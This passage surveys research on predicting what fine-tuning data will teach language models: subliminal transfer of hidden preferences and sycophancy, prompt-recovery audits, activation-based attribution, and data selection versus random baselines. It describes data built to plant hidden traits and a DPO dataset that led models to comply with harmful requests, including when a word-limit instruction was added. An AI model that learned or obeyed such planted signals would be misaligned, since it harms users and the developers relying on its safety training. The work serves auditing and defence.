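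### Data on which the selection has little effect

LLS needs a pool whose pairs push the model in different directions. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried it on a pool without that variety, where a large Qwen model had written every chosen response and a very small one every rejected response. They selected pairs for sycophancy and measured how often the student abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The selected pairs raised this rate hardly more than random pairs did, although the same method worked on Tulu 2.5.

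The linear account offers an explanation. If the same two models wrote every pair, the difference vectors share a large component that reflects how the two models differ. Any subset will contain that component, so a random sample already pushes the student about as hard as a selected one. Blank and colleagues concluded that the signal for sycophancy was spread over the whole dataset, so filtering with LLS could not remove it without discarding a large share of the data.

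The same reasoning explains why LLS should be weaker for supervised fine-tuning. The SFT version scores a single response by $\log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$, with no rejected response's score to subtract. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that SFT datasets are often less diverse and that their response vectors all point towards another behaviour, such as being a helpful assistant. Suppose each response has a component of 5 in that shared direction and 0.02 in the direction of the target behaviour. Over 25,000 examples these add up to 125,000 and 500, so training mostly teaches the shared behaviour. In a preference pair, both responses may have the component of 5, in which case it cancels.

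Blank and colleagues' results indirectly support the value of the contrast between responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, and six other methods that compare responses matched or exceeded DPO. They trained on the full dataset, so they did not test LLS. The SFT version can still be useful, since Feng and colleagues cite experiments by Shah and co-workers in which selecting data by its score strengthened a hidden preference under SFT.

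### Assumptions that remain untested

The experiments show that a high score helps predict what training will do. They are much weaker evidence for the low-rank explanation, because low rank was measured in models as they stand and the explanation is about how fine-tuning changes them. To test it directly, researchers would have to estimate the response vectors before and after training and check that they had barely moved compared with the default vector. They would also have to compare the vectors of different model families on the kind of data they want to select. Stanford's slides end with the question of whether low rank or something else explains these effects.

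Researchers have proposed several rival explanations for subliminal learning. One is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens. Another is that the effect comes from the rare positions in a text where models with different preferences would choose different tokens. A third is that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its internal activations. Feng and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether subliminal learning and LLS share a mechanism.

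The blog post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* raises the possibility of a streetlight effect, in which researchers notice linear patterns because they are easy to study. It also notes that the experiments are fragile. For example, GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through number sequences but not through code.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a subset with twice the total score would have twice the effect, as the formula for the first update implies. If a top fraction of the pairs beats a random sample, the ranking must be better than chance, but that doesn't establish this proportionality. Testing it would require training on many subsets with different totals, as in the retraining tests of influence scores.

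LLS also relies on the system prompt describing the behaviour well. The score measures which text becomes more likely when the scoring model is given the prompt. A small model told to be "extremely sycophantic" may add compliments without changing its answers to factual questions. Pairs selected with that prompt could teach a developer's model to flatter without changing its tendency to give in under pressure. Comparing the pairs selected with several wordings of the prompt would be a check that takes little compute.

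### Recovering the prompt from the data

A developer may instead want to start with a dataset and find out what behaviour it would teach. Hu and colleagues built a method for this called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which searches for the system prompt that makes an unmodified model fit the training data best. The model's weights stay fixed, so a developer can use SALVE before any fine-tuning.

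The idea is easiest to justify for text that a model wrote under a hidden system prompt. The expected SFT loss under a candidate prompt equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the model with the hidden prompt and the model with the candidate. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two prompts are the same, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and no filtering, and it doesn't give a way to search all possible prompts.

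SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

1. It puts a block of adjustable vectors (128 for SFT data, 256 for preference pairs) where the system prompt would be, and tunes them by gradient descent to lower the training loss.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often responds with a readable description of what the vectors do, but sometimes only with a generic phrase about being helpful.
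3. It builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts, measures the training loss with each of the 64 results as the system prompt, and keeps the best four.

On number sequences from models with a favourite animal, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Models given these prompts named that animal 88% of the time, compared with 5% under their default prompt. Seven methods that search for text without asking the model to describe the vectors never produced a prompt that named the animal. Three of them clearly lowered the loss on the data, but their prompts were gibberish.

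SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had almost no effect on the student, as happened with two Llama 3 models. Standard LoRA training did not teach those models the preference, but adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt in training and testing did, as did training only the table that converts tokens to vectors. An audit of this kind can therefore flag a trait that a developer's own training would never produce, or would produce only after a change of settings.

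For preference pairs, SALVE minimises the DPO loss instead. With the unprompted model as reference, a pair's loss under a system prompt is $-\log \sigma(\beta w)$, where $w$ is the pair's unnormalised LLS score for that prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$, the owl prompt lowers the loss on the bedtime pair from 0.69 to 0.44. SALVE therefore searches for the prompt that gives the dataset high LLS scores. The original prompt scores well by construction in the model that selected the data, so recovering it with other models is a more demanding test.

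Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times for each of the five students on the sycophancy and misalignment subsets. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training might change the model, and a second AI judged whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost every student, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt from which the auditor could usually identify the trait. On random subsets, SALVE nearly always returned generic prompts that scored close to zero.

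The prompts can also mislead. One from the sycophancy data included a remark about carbohydrates, and the Qwen model's version of the misalignment prompt switched into Chinese. An auditor who doesn't already know what the data teaches has to decide which parts of a prompt describe the data and which the model made up. Every dataset in these tests had a deliberately planted hidden effect. A single prompt can express much less than fine-tuning can teach, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so SALVE may report a dataset's strongest effect and miss a weaker one that matters more.

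## Can a model's internal activations predict what a dataset will teach?

SALVE summarises a dataset in a single prompt. Activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text, can instead give separate predictions for many behaviours.

### From two responses to a predicted change

The developer runs the model on the data before fine-tuning it. Write $h(x,y)$ for the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each preference pair then has a difference vector, and its score for a behaviour is the component of that vector along a direction $v$ that represents the behaviour:

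$$d = h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-), \qquad \text{score} = d \cdot v.$$

A common way to find $v$ is to take the average activations for responses that show the behaviour and subtract the average for responses that do not.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, one for warmth and one for accuracy. In the pair about Australia's capital, "No, it's Canberra" might have activations of (0.2, 0.9), and "Lovely guess, and yes, it's Sydney!" might have (0.9, 0.1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the pair a score of −0.7 for warmth and +0.8 for accuracy. A real layer has thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the developer has to find $v$ first. Averaging the scores over all pairs gives a prediction for the whole dataset.

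Bhalla and colleagues explain why training might follow these differences by splitting the reward in DPO's ideal solution into a sum of terms for separate concepts:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \log c_k(x,y) + K(x).$$

Here $c_k$ measures how strongly the response expresses concept $k$, and $K(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. If the chosen responses flatter the user more than the rejected ones do, the sum contains a term for flattery, even if nobody meant to reward it.

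The sum assumes that the concepts vary independently. If bold text and tables nearly always appear together, the data cannot show which of them the labels reward. The activation score also leaves out the weight in the DPO gradient, so a pair that the model learns to rank correctly within a few steps counts as much as one that takes the whole run.

### Finding the concepts in a preference dataset

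Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's layer 24 activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as scripture or a refusal. Autoencoders often split one concept into many narrow features, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together.

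Their main method has three steps:

1. Cluster the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response is the chosen one.
2. For each pair, count a feature as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected response and 0 otherwise. Average these values over each group of features.
3. Subtract the average outside a cluster from the average inside it.

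For example, refusal features might average −0.30 in a cluster of responses about weapons and +0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.35 predicts that training will make the model refuse less often on that subject.

Clustering without the labels keeps the test from being circular, because a cluster can contain both pairs whose labels favour a concept and pairs whose labels oppose it. Subtracting the outside average removes differences found across the whole dataset. For instance, chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only the results that had the same sign in both halves.

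Another version of the method selects prompts with similar features and measures how their chosen responses differ from their rejected ones, then compares this difference with the one for other prompts. This can distinguish data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that teaches it to refuse harmless ones.

### What the $R^2$ of 0.9 compares

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, passed both sets through the autoencoder and measured how much each group of features had changed. A straight line relating the predicted changes to the measured ones accounts for 90% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). The version that starts from prompts had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Its clusters often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs,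 so many may be too small to change the model noticeably.

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is high, but it does not mean that the method predicts 90% of a model's new behaviours. The prompts came from the training data, so the result does not show how far the changes carry over to other prompts. The prediction and the measurement also use the same features, so a behaviour that the dictionary describes badly could be missing from both. The groups of features are not independent either. A general shift towards longer and more heavily formatted answers would change many of them at once, so predicting that shift alone would account for much of the variation.

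Tests of behaviour outside the feature dictionary are therefore more informative. The main method found many Dolci pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response refused. Standard safety benchmarks confirmed that DPO made the model comply with more harmful requests, and the same happened with three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ai2, which develops Olmo, has published an account of the finding. The researchers could trace part of the problem to specific examples because Ai2 releases the individual responses.

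Many of these examples present the request as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test prompt that asks about a character's illegally modified handgun, supposedly for a thriller. The model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterwards.

The prompt-based version found narrower problems:

- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links, almost all of them invented.
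- It praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics.
- It became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from.
- It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. In the training pairs, the rejected response was a polite refusal.

Few developers would think to test for the last of these. General sycophancy benchmarks also showed little difference overall, so they missed the change in physics answers. The method can therefore find problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. But the researchers chose the most striking cases to report, so these cases do not show how often a flagged cluster leads to a real change in behaviour.

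### Changing what the data teaches

Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, the simplest remedy is to filter out the pairs or tokens that teach it. Bhalla and colleagues also tested reward shaping, which keeps the data but replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the response expresses the concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Two other methods supply the concept during training so that the model has less reason to learn it. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations, and inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt. The developer removes the added direction or prompt after training.

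The researchers first tried these methods on behaviours they had planted. In one experiment, they rewrote 5% of the data to include goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. All four methods greatly reduced these mentions.

Problems that were already in Dolci were harder to fix. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. With a large enough $\lambda$, it can teach the opposite of a behaviour, while filtering can at most stop the data from teaching that behaviour. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safety.

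For each of the four narrow behaviours, the best method reduced the problem on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers filtered out the unwanted kind of fan fiction by searching for patterns in the text, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a larger cluster of such stories in Olmo's SFT data and suggest that other fiction in the preference data may have strengthened a tendency the model already had. A selection rule that removes every example of a behaviour can therefore leave data that encourages it indirectly.

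When concepts are not independent, reducing one can also reduce others. In a formatting experiment, the researchers tried to reduce one habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables, and most methods reduced the others too. Methods based on autoencoder features had fewer of these side effects, but they also reduced the intended habit by less.

### Value changes in Olmo

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tests whether activations can predict changes in a model's values. Values here are general considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that affect the model's answers to subjective questions. The test has 43,960 questions, each with an implicit choice between two of 265 values. An AI judge compares the model's answers with graded examples, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the results into a score for each value. Olmo's scores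 for safety-related values rose during SFT for instruction following and fell during DPO.

To predict these changes, the researchers used the graded examples to find a direction for each value. They then averaged the activation differences over the preference data and projected the result onto each direction to predict a ranking of the 265 values. A positive projection alone does not show that a value will rise, because its direction may contain a generic component that matches almost any dataset.

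Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes in values during DPO in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often. For some values, such as intellectual property rights, the answers graded as most favourable are consistently refusals, so scores for those values tend to fall together when a model refuses less. A method that detected only the drop in refusals could rank many of the values roughly correctly, so the correlation is closer to one successful prediction than to 265 separate ones.

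The researchers built another version of the test, with questions less likely to prompt refusals and no refusals in the graded answers. Changes in values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, which suggests that the values share a broader safety component. For some models, the activation method predicted changes better than a ranking of the values by how often they involve refusals. The researchers describe their overall results as "somewhat inconclusive".

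Comparing only the chosen and rejected responses can give the wrong prediction. In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make Olmo safer. Instead, it made Olmo less safe. The chosen responses were much less safe than the answers Olmo would have given by itself. On an invented safety scale, Olmo's own answers might score 0.9, the chosen responses 0.4 and the rejected responses 0.1. The chosen responses score 0.3 higher than the rejected ones, but training Olmo towards them would lower its score from 0.9.

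A related limit appeared when the researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping reverses the sign of every activation difference but keeps its size, so the method predicts equal and opposite changes. But the swapped data, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more. Olmo had already learned to refuse in earlier training, and reinforcing that behaviour was easier than undoing it.

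### Whether the model's own activations are necessary

Text embeddings are a simpler alternative to activations. They are vectors from a separate model designed to measure similarity of meaning, so a developer can compute them without access to the model being trained. In the Olmo study, embeddings predicted value changes better than activations did for SFT, but worse for DPO.

Activations had a clearer advantage over embeddings on a dataset of buggy code. Training on this dataset lowered some of Olmo's safety-related values. Embeddings could not predict this because the text was only about programming, but predictions from activations correlated moderately with the changes. This suggests that activations contain information about what the model associates with bad code, beyond the topic of the text.

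Embeddings can still reveal harmful preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the embeddings of two responses. Using only 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair, they achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. In data from LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

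The examples that define a behaviour may matter as much as the choice of representation. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) compares how similar values are with how training on them generalises. The correlation was 0.05 when the researchers embedded written descriptions of the values, and substantially higher when they embedded examples of the behaviour with the same embedding model. They also measured how similar the values were to one another in the activations of several Olmo and Qwen models. These patterns of similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.84 between models, so how values relate to one another in the activations may not depend much on which model the developer uses.

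### Injecting a dataset's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, don't compare responses or look for a direction. They call the task of predicting unintended behaviour from a dataset Data2Behavior. Their method averages the activations $h_i$ at the last token of each of the $n$ training examples and adds the result to the model's activations $a$ as it answers a test question:

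$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \tilde a = a + \alpha \bar h.$$

They do this at every layer, scaling the injection by a factor $\alpha$. They then use the model's answers to predict how it will behave after training.

Four of the datasets came from earlier work on hidden preferences. Each was meant to make a model favour one target (the panda, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City). People and language models had filtered out examples that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite, in per cent.

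| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The panda and UK predictions are close to the results. For Reagan, the method predicted the direction but only about a seventh of the increase. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the actual result was a collapse. The four predicted changes are in the right order, but they span only 5.4 points, while the actual changes span 161. A developer therefore could not have used these predictions to tell a small shift from a near-total one.

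The choice of scaling factor makes even the correct directions less impressive. Wang and colleagues tried factors between 0 and 8 and reported the "best result" as the prediction. Judging by their published results for individual factors, "best" seems to mean the highest rate, not the most accurate one. For example, training on instructions that included safety topics gave an unsafe-response rate of 41.85%. A factor of 1 gave 43.25%, but they reported the 47.25% from a factor of 2.

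A factor of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate over a range that includes 0 cannot be lower than the original rate, apart from sampling noise. If Wang and colleagues chose every factor to give the highest rate, the method could not have predicted the drop for New York, and a predicted rise for the other targets is weak evidence that it works.

The comparison with random vectors has a related problem. Injecting them gave a panda rate of 1.7%, compared with 25.8% for the method. A factor of 0 would have left the rate at 13.4%, so the random vectors were not tested with the same choice of factors as the method.

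Training on ordinary data offers a better comparison for the New York result. After that training, the model named New York only 0.8% of the time, 2.6 points less than after training on the New York dataset. The New York dataset may therefore have encouraged the preference slightly while fine-tuning in general removed it. The predicted direction could be right in this narrower sense, but a developer who relied on the prediction would have expected a rate of 83% and got 3.4%. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary data generally caused much smaller shifts, but they count changes below a threshold as zero and set the threshold separately for each model and task.

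There is better evidence that the average activation contains some information about the target. In tests with 4 to 256 of the Reagan examples, adding the average at a factor of 1 raised the rate from 9.4% to 15–19%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 4–7%. At a factor of 3, the rate fell sharply, because injections that strong tend to make the model produce nonsense.

The safety results are less consistent. For the dataset with safety topics, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate from 40.75% to as much as 48%, slightly more than adding it did, so the change may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data. The method also ranked the datasets wrongly. It predicted more unsafe behaviour from both sets of ordinary instructions than from either secure or insecure code, but training on either code dataset led to higher unsafe rates.

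A convincing test would fix the scaling factor on some datasets and then make predictions for others, including some that lower the target behaviour. The method took 449 seconds of GPU time for the panda dataset, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested it only on whole datasets. In their bias tests, every example came from a set built to create the preference, and they expect mixtures with normal data to be harder. They leave scoring individual examples to future work, so the method cannot yet select training data.

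### Removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining

The strongest evidence that activation differences can identify influential examples comes from an experiment that retrained the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) investigates an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words".

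The researchers collected 150 prompts that produced this behaviour. For each prompt, they ran the model's answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model and subtracted their activations. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between this direction and the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

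Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 separate test prompts. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Dropping every pair that contained a response from the four worst of the dataset's 20 language models reduced harmful responses by 84%. Both removing and relabelling the top pairs slightly increased unnecessary refusals.

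Removing pairs by this ranking worked better than removing the same number using an adapted version of LESS or an AI judge that compared the toxicity of the responses, except in the test that removed the fewest pairs, where both alternatives did better. Ranking the full dataset by activations took about 12 GPU-hours, or $30, while LESS cost about $320 and the AI judge $500. Luo and colleagues had found that deleting the examples with the highest influence scores had small and inconsistent effects on abstention. Goodfire's result shows that editing the top-ranked pairs can reliably reduce at least one behaviour, though Goodfire removed a larger share of the data than they did.

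The experiment does not show that a developer could have predicted the behaviour before training. The direction was built using answers from the model after DPO, and the researchers had to discover the behaviour before they could collect those answers. The $30 figure also excludes the original training run. A developer could try to build a similar direction from hand-written examples of compliance and refusal, but would still need to know that formatting instructions were worth testing.

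Ranking the pairs also doesn't show what the dataset as a whole will teach. The lowest-ranked OLMo 2 pairs taught the opposite lesson, because the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that every behaviour has a most and a least influential example, whichever way the model changes. Predicting that change also requires estimating which group of examples will have the larger effect.

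## Do high-scoring subsets train better models than random ones?

Goodfire used an activation score to decide which preference pairs to remove. Developers more often use scores to decide which examples to keep. They could instead keep the same number at random, which takes almost no compute and preserves much of the pool's variety. A score is worth computing only if the examples it selects train a better model than a random subset does.

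### Ten bands of distance from a target task

Nayak and colleagues ran the most thorough test. Their pool was about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, a mixture of public instruction datasets. They used five target tasks: BBH (reasoning puzzles), Codex (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics), TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) and MMLU-Pro (academic and professional exam questions). Each task had a target set of 8 to 81 examples.

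The study measured the distance between each candidate and the target set in three ways. LESS compares gradients. RDS+ compares activations from the model to be trained, averaged with more weight on later tokens. EMBED compares vectors from GTR-T5, a small model that turns sentences into embeddings.

For each task and method, they ordered the whole pool by greedy round-robin and split it into ten equal bands. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the first 500 examples from each band. If closeness to the target set predicts usefulness, results should get steadily worse from the first band to the tenth.

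With LESS, the loss on the target set rose steadily with distance, and the closest band had the lowest loss on all five tasks. With RDS+ and EMBED, distance hardly predicted loss. The farthest band had the lowest loss for RDS+ on BBH and for EMBED on MMLU-Pro.

LESS distance also predicted task performance, with a strong correlation on four of the five tasks. But models trained on the nearest EMBED band did better than those trained on the nearest LESS band on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher target-set loss. A developer who chose the method with the lower loss would have picked the worse one on those tasks.

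Nayak and colleagues then divided the nearest band into ten narrower ones and repeated the experiment. With LESS, loss still rose with distance, but task performance barely changed. The gradient score identified the most useful tenth of the pool, but its ranking within that tenth made little difference to task performance.

### Why a lower loss may not mean better answers

One reason for the gap is that the researchers computed the loss on the same examples they had used for scoring, rather than on held-out ones. LESS is designed to select data that lowers the loss on those examples, so its low loss partly reflects that design. For GSM8K, eight target examples represented 1,319 test problems.

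The loss also depends on wording that the test ignores. In a worked answer of 60 tokens, the final number may be a single token, which has one-sixtieth of the weight in the average loss but determines whether the answer is right. A model can lower its loss by copying the style of the sample answers without getting better at arithmetic.

The test setup may widen the gap. The test prompts for BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA include examples from the target set as demonstrations. When the prompt already shows the right format, a model gains less from having learned it in training.

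### Results by budget, model and pool

In the next experiment, Nayak and colleagues selected subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples and included random selection as a baseline. They trained three models for each method and subset size.

LESS had the lowest target-set loss on every task, while RDS+ and EMBED sometimes had a higher loss than random selection. LESS also gave the best task performance on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random subsets usually did worse at small budgets, but the gap narrowed as the budget grew. On TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, they often matched or beat other selection methods.

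The procedure for turning scores into a subset also affected the results. With LESS scores, round-robin did best at small budgets. At larger budgets, methods based on optimal transport, which choose examples to match the target set as a whole, did better. The doubly greedy procedure from the original LESS paper did consistently worse than the others on three of the five tasks.

A theorem in the paper limits how much selection can gain over random sampling. Leaving out one smaller term, it says that

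$$L(\theta_{\text{random}}) - L(\theta_{\text{closest}}) \le C\big(c\,B^{-1/d} + W(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{Q}) + W(\mathcal{S}^*,\mathcal{Q})\big).$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, $B$ is the budget, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation, and $C$ and $c$ don't depend on $B$. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points must move to turn one set into another. It appears twice, between the pool $\mathcal{D}$ and the target set $\mathcal{Q}$, and between the closest possible subset $\mathcal{S}^*$ and $\mathcal{Q}$.

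Only the first term is certain to shrink as the budget grows, and it shrinks very slowly. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers the term by about 0.04%. If the data varied in only ten dimensions, the term would fall by 26%. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The theorem is therefore consistent with the shrinking advantage of selection but does little to explain it. Its second term is more informative, because it allows a larger gain from selection when the pool is less like the target task.

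The results were less clear for four newer models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. LESS distance still predicted target-set loss, but it predicted task performance less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had much more pretraining. LESS with round-robin remained the best of the three methods on most tasks. But on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B did better before fine-tuning than after training on any of the subsets. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the model had nothing more to learn from the pool, or that the test questions had leaked into its pretraining data.

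They also repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer and more carefully curated dataset. RDS+ and EMBED now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, while LESS was consistently better on TyDiQA. Random selection was again competitive at larger budgets. The best method for one pool may therefore not be the best for another.

### Two studies from 2024

Two earlier studies had already found that selection methods often failed to beat random subsets. Their models are now several generations old, but we can still learn from their designs.

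In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on two large pools, OpenHermes (about a million examples) and WildChat (about 440,000 English conversations). They selected subsets of 10,000 and 50,000 examples and compared them with five random subsets. The table gives average scores for the 10,000-example subsets across tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction-following.

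| Pool and model | Before training | Five random subsets | Six selection methods | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 52.9 | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 43.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 52.9 | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 43.2 | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 54.6 |

The six methods produced 24 results. Five were better than the best of the five random subsets, and ten were worse than the worst. If selection had made no difference, each result would have had a one-in-six chance of beating all five subsets and the same chance of losing to all five, so we would expect about four of each. The methods therefore helped about as often as chance would predict, but did harm more often than that.

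The researchers also ran significance tests, and no method was significantly better than random, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.92. These tests are weaker evidence than the table because, as the paper describes them, they compare a method's scores on different tasks with the random models' scores on those tasks. Qwen2 scores about 80 on mathematics and 35 on instruction following, so differences between tasks could hide a consistent advantage of two or three points.

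The study was also a poor test of LESS, which needs a target set to select for. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a generally capable model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target set. A random subset already resembles that target set, so LESS had little room to improve on random selection.

One simple rule, which grouped similar examples into clusters and chose by length within each cluster, beat the random subsets for Llama 3. It gave averages of 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat. For Qwen2, it did no better than random selection.

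In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested smaller pools but more combinations. They trained the original Llama 7B in over 60 configurations, using four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and selecting up to 10,000. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, only one of the four methods they tested, DEITA, consistently beat random selection. DEITA scores examples with a trained model and skips those too similar to ones already chosen.

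A method's results at one subset size did not predict its results at another. On the Dolly dataset, selecting by Instruction-Following Difficulty was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Rankings also differed between benchmarks. At the largest subset size, methods that did better on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

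The study also included a "strict random" baseline, drawn only from examples that none of the methods had selected. This baseline did worse than everything else in most tests, so together the methods had identified useful examples, even though no single method reliably beat an ordinary random sample.

### Selecting from pools of millions

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether selection works better with the amounts of data that developers use. They used a pool of 5.8 million examples and a random sample of 200,000 from it. The first two columns of the table give average scores across seven tasks, with Llama 2 7B trained separately for each task. The last column gives the results for a single model that had to do all seven.

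| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Instruction-Following Difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
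| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Every method that did not use the target tasks did worse than random selection. Two of the methods that did use them, RDS+ and GTR embeddings, improved substantially when selecting from the larger pool. LESS required too much compute to run on 5.8 million examples.

The balanced random baseline takes equal numbers of examples from each source dataset. When selecting 326,000 examples, it scored three points higher than plain random sampling, because a single dataset makes up 71% of the pool. NV-Embed scored higher than plain random sampling but lower than the balanced baseline, so whether it "beats random" depends on which baseline a paper reports.

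Most of the RDS+ advantage came from a few tasks. With 326,000 examples, it did slightly worse than the balanced baseline on BBH and MMLU but beat it by 13.4 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, which accounts for more than half of the average gain.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The RDS+ results come from single runs, while the random results are averages of three. Ivison and colleagues also chose the details of RDS+ by testing variants on the same seven tasks. This tuning probably did not decide the outcome, because a version that weighted every token equally scored 45.8 in the first column, still ahead of LESS.

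On a newer pool of 4.8 million examples, RDS+ selected 939,000 to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection, a much smaller gain. Selecting for the wrong target can be much worse than selecting at random. When the researchers replaced the target set with prompts from Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, the average fell to 67.3. The AlpacaEval score rose, but scores for reading comprehension and multilingual questions fell by around 20 points.

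### What scoring costs

A developer who selects data to save compute has to count the compute spent on scoring. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) gives a simple condition. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training tokens that the model still processes after selection, and let $\rho$ be the cost of selection divided by the cost of training on the full pool. Ignoring the cost of keeping the scores up to date, selection saves compute only if

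$$\rho + \alpha < 1.$$

Ivison and colleagues estimate $\rho$. For a model with $N$ parameters, they count $6N$ operations per token for a training step and $2N$ for a forward pass. Two epochs on the full pool therefore take $12N$ operations per token. In their setup, LESS computes gradients at three checkpoints, which takes $18N$. Scoring alone uses 1.5 times as much compute as training on the full pool, so LESS cannot save compute at any budget.

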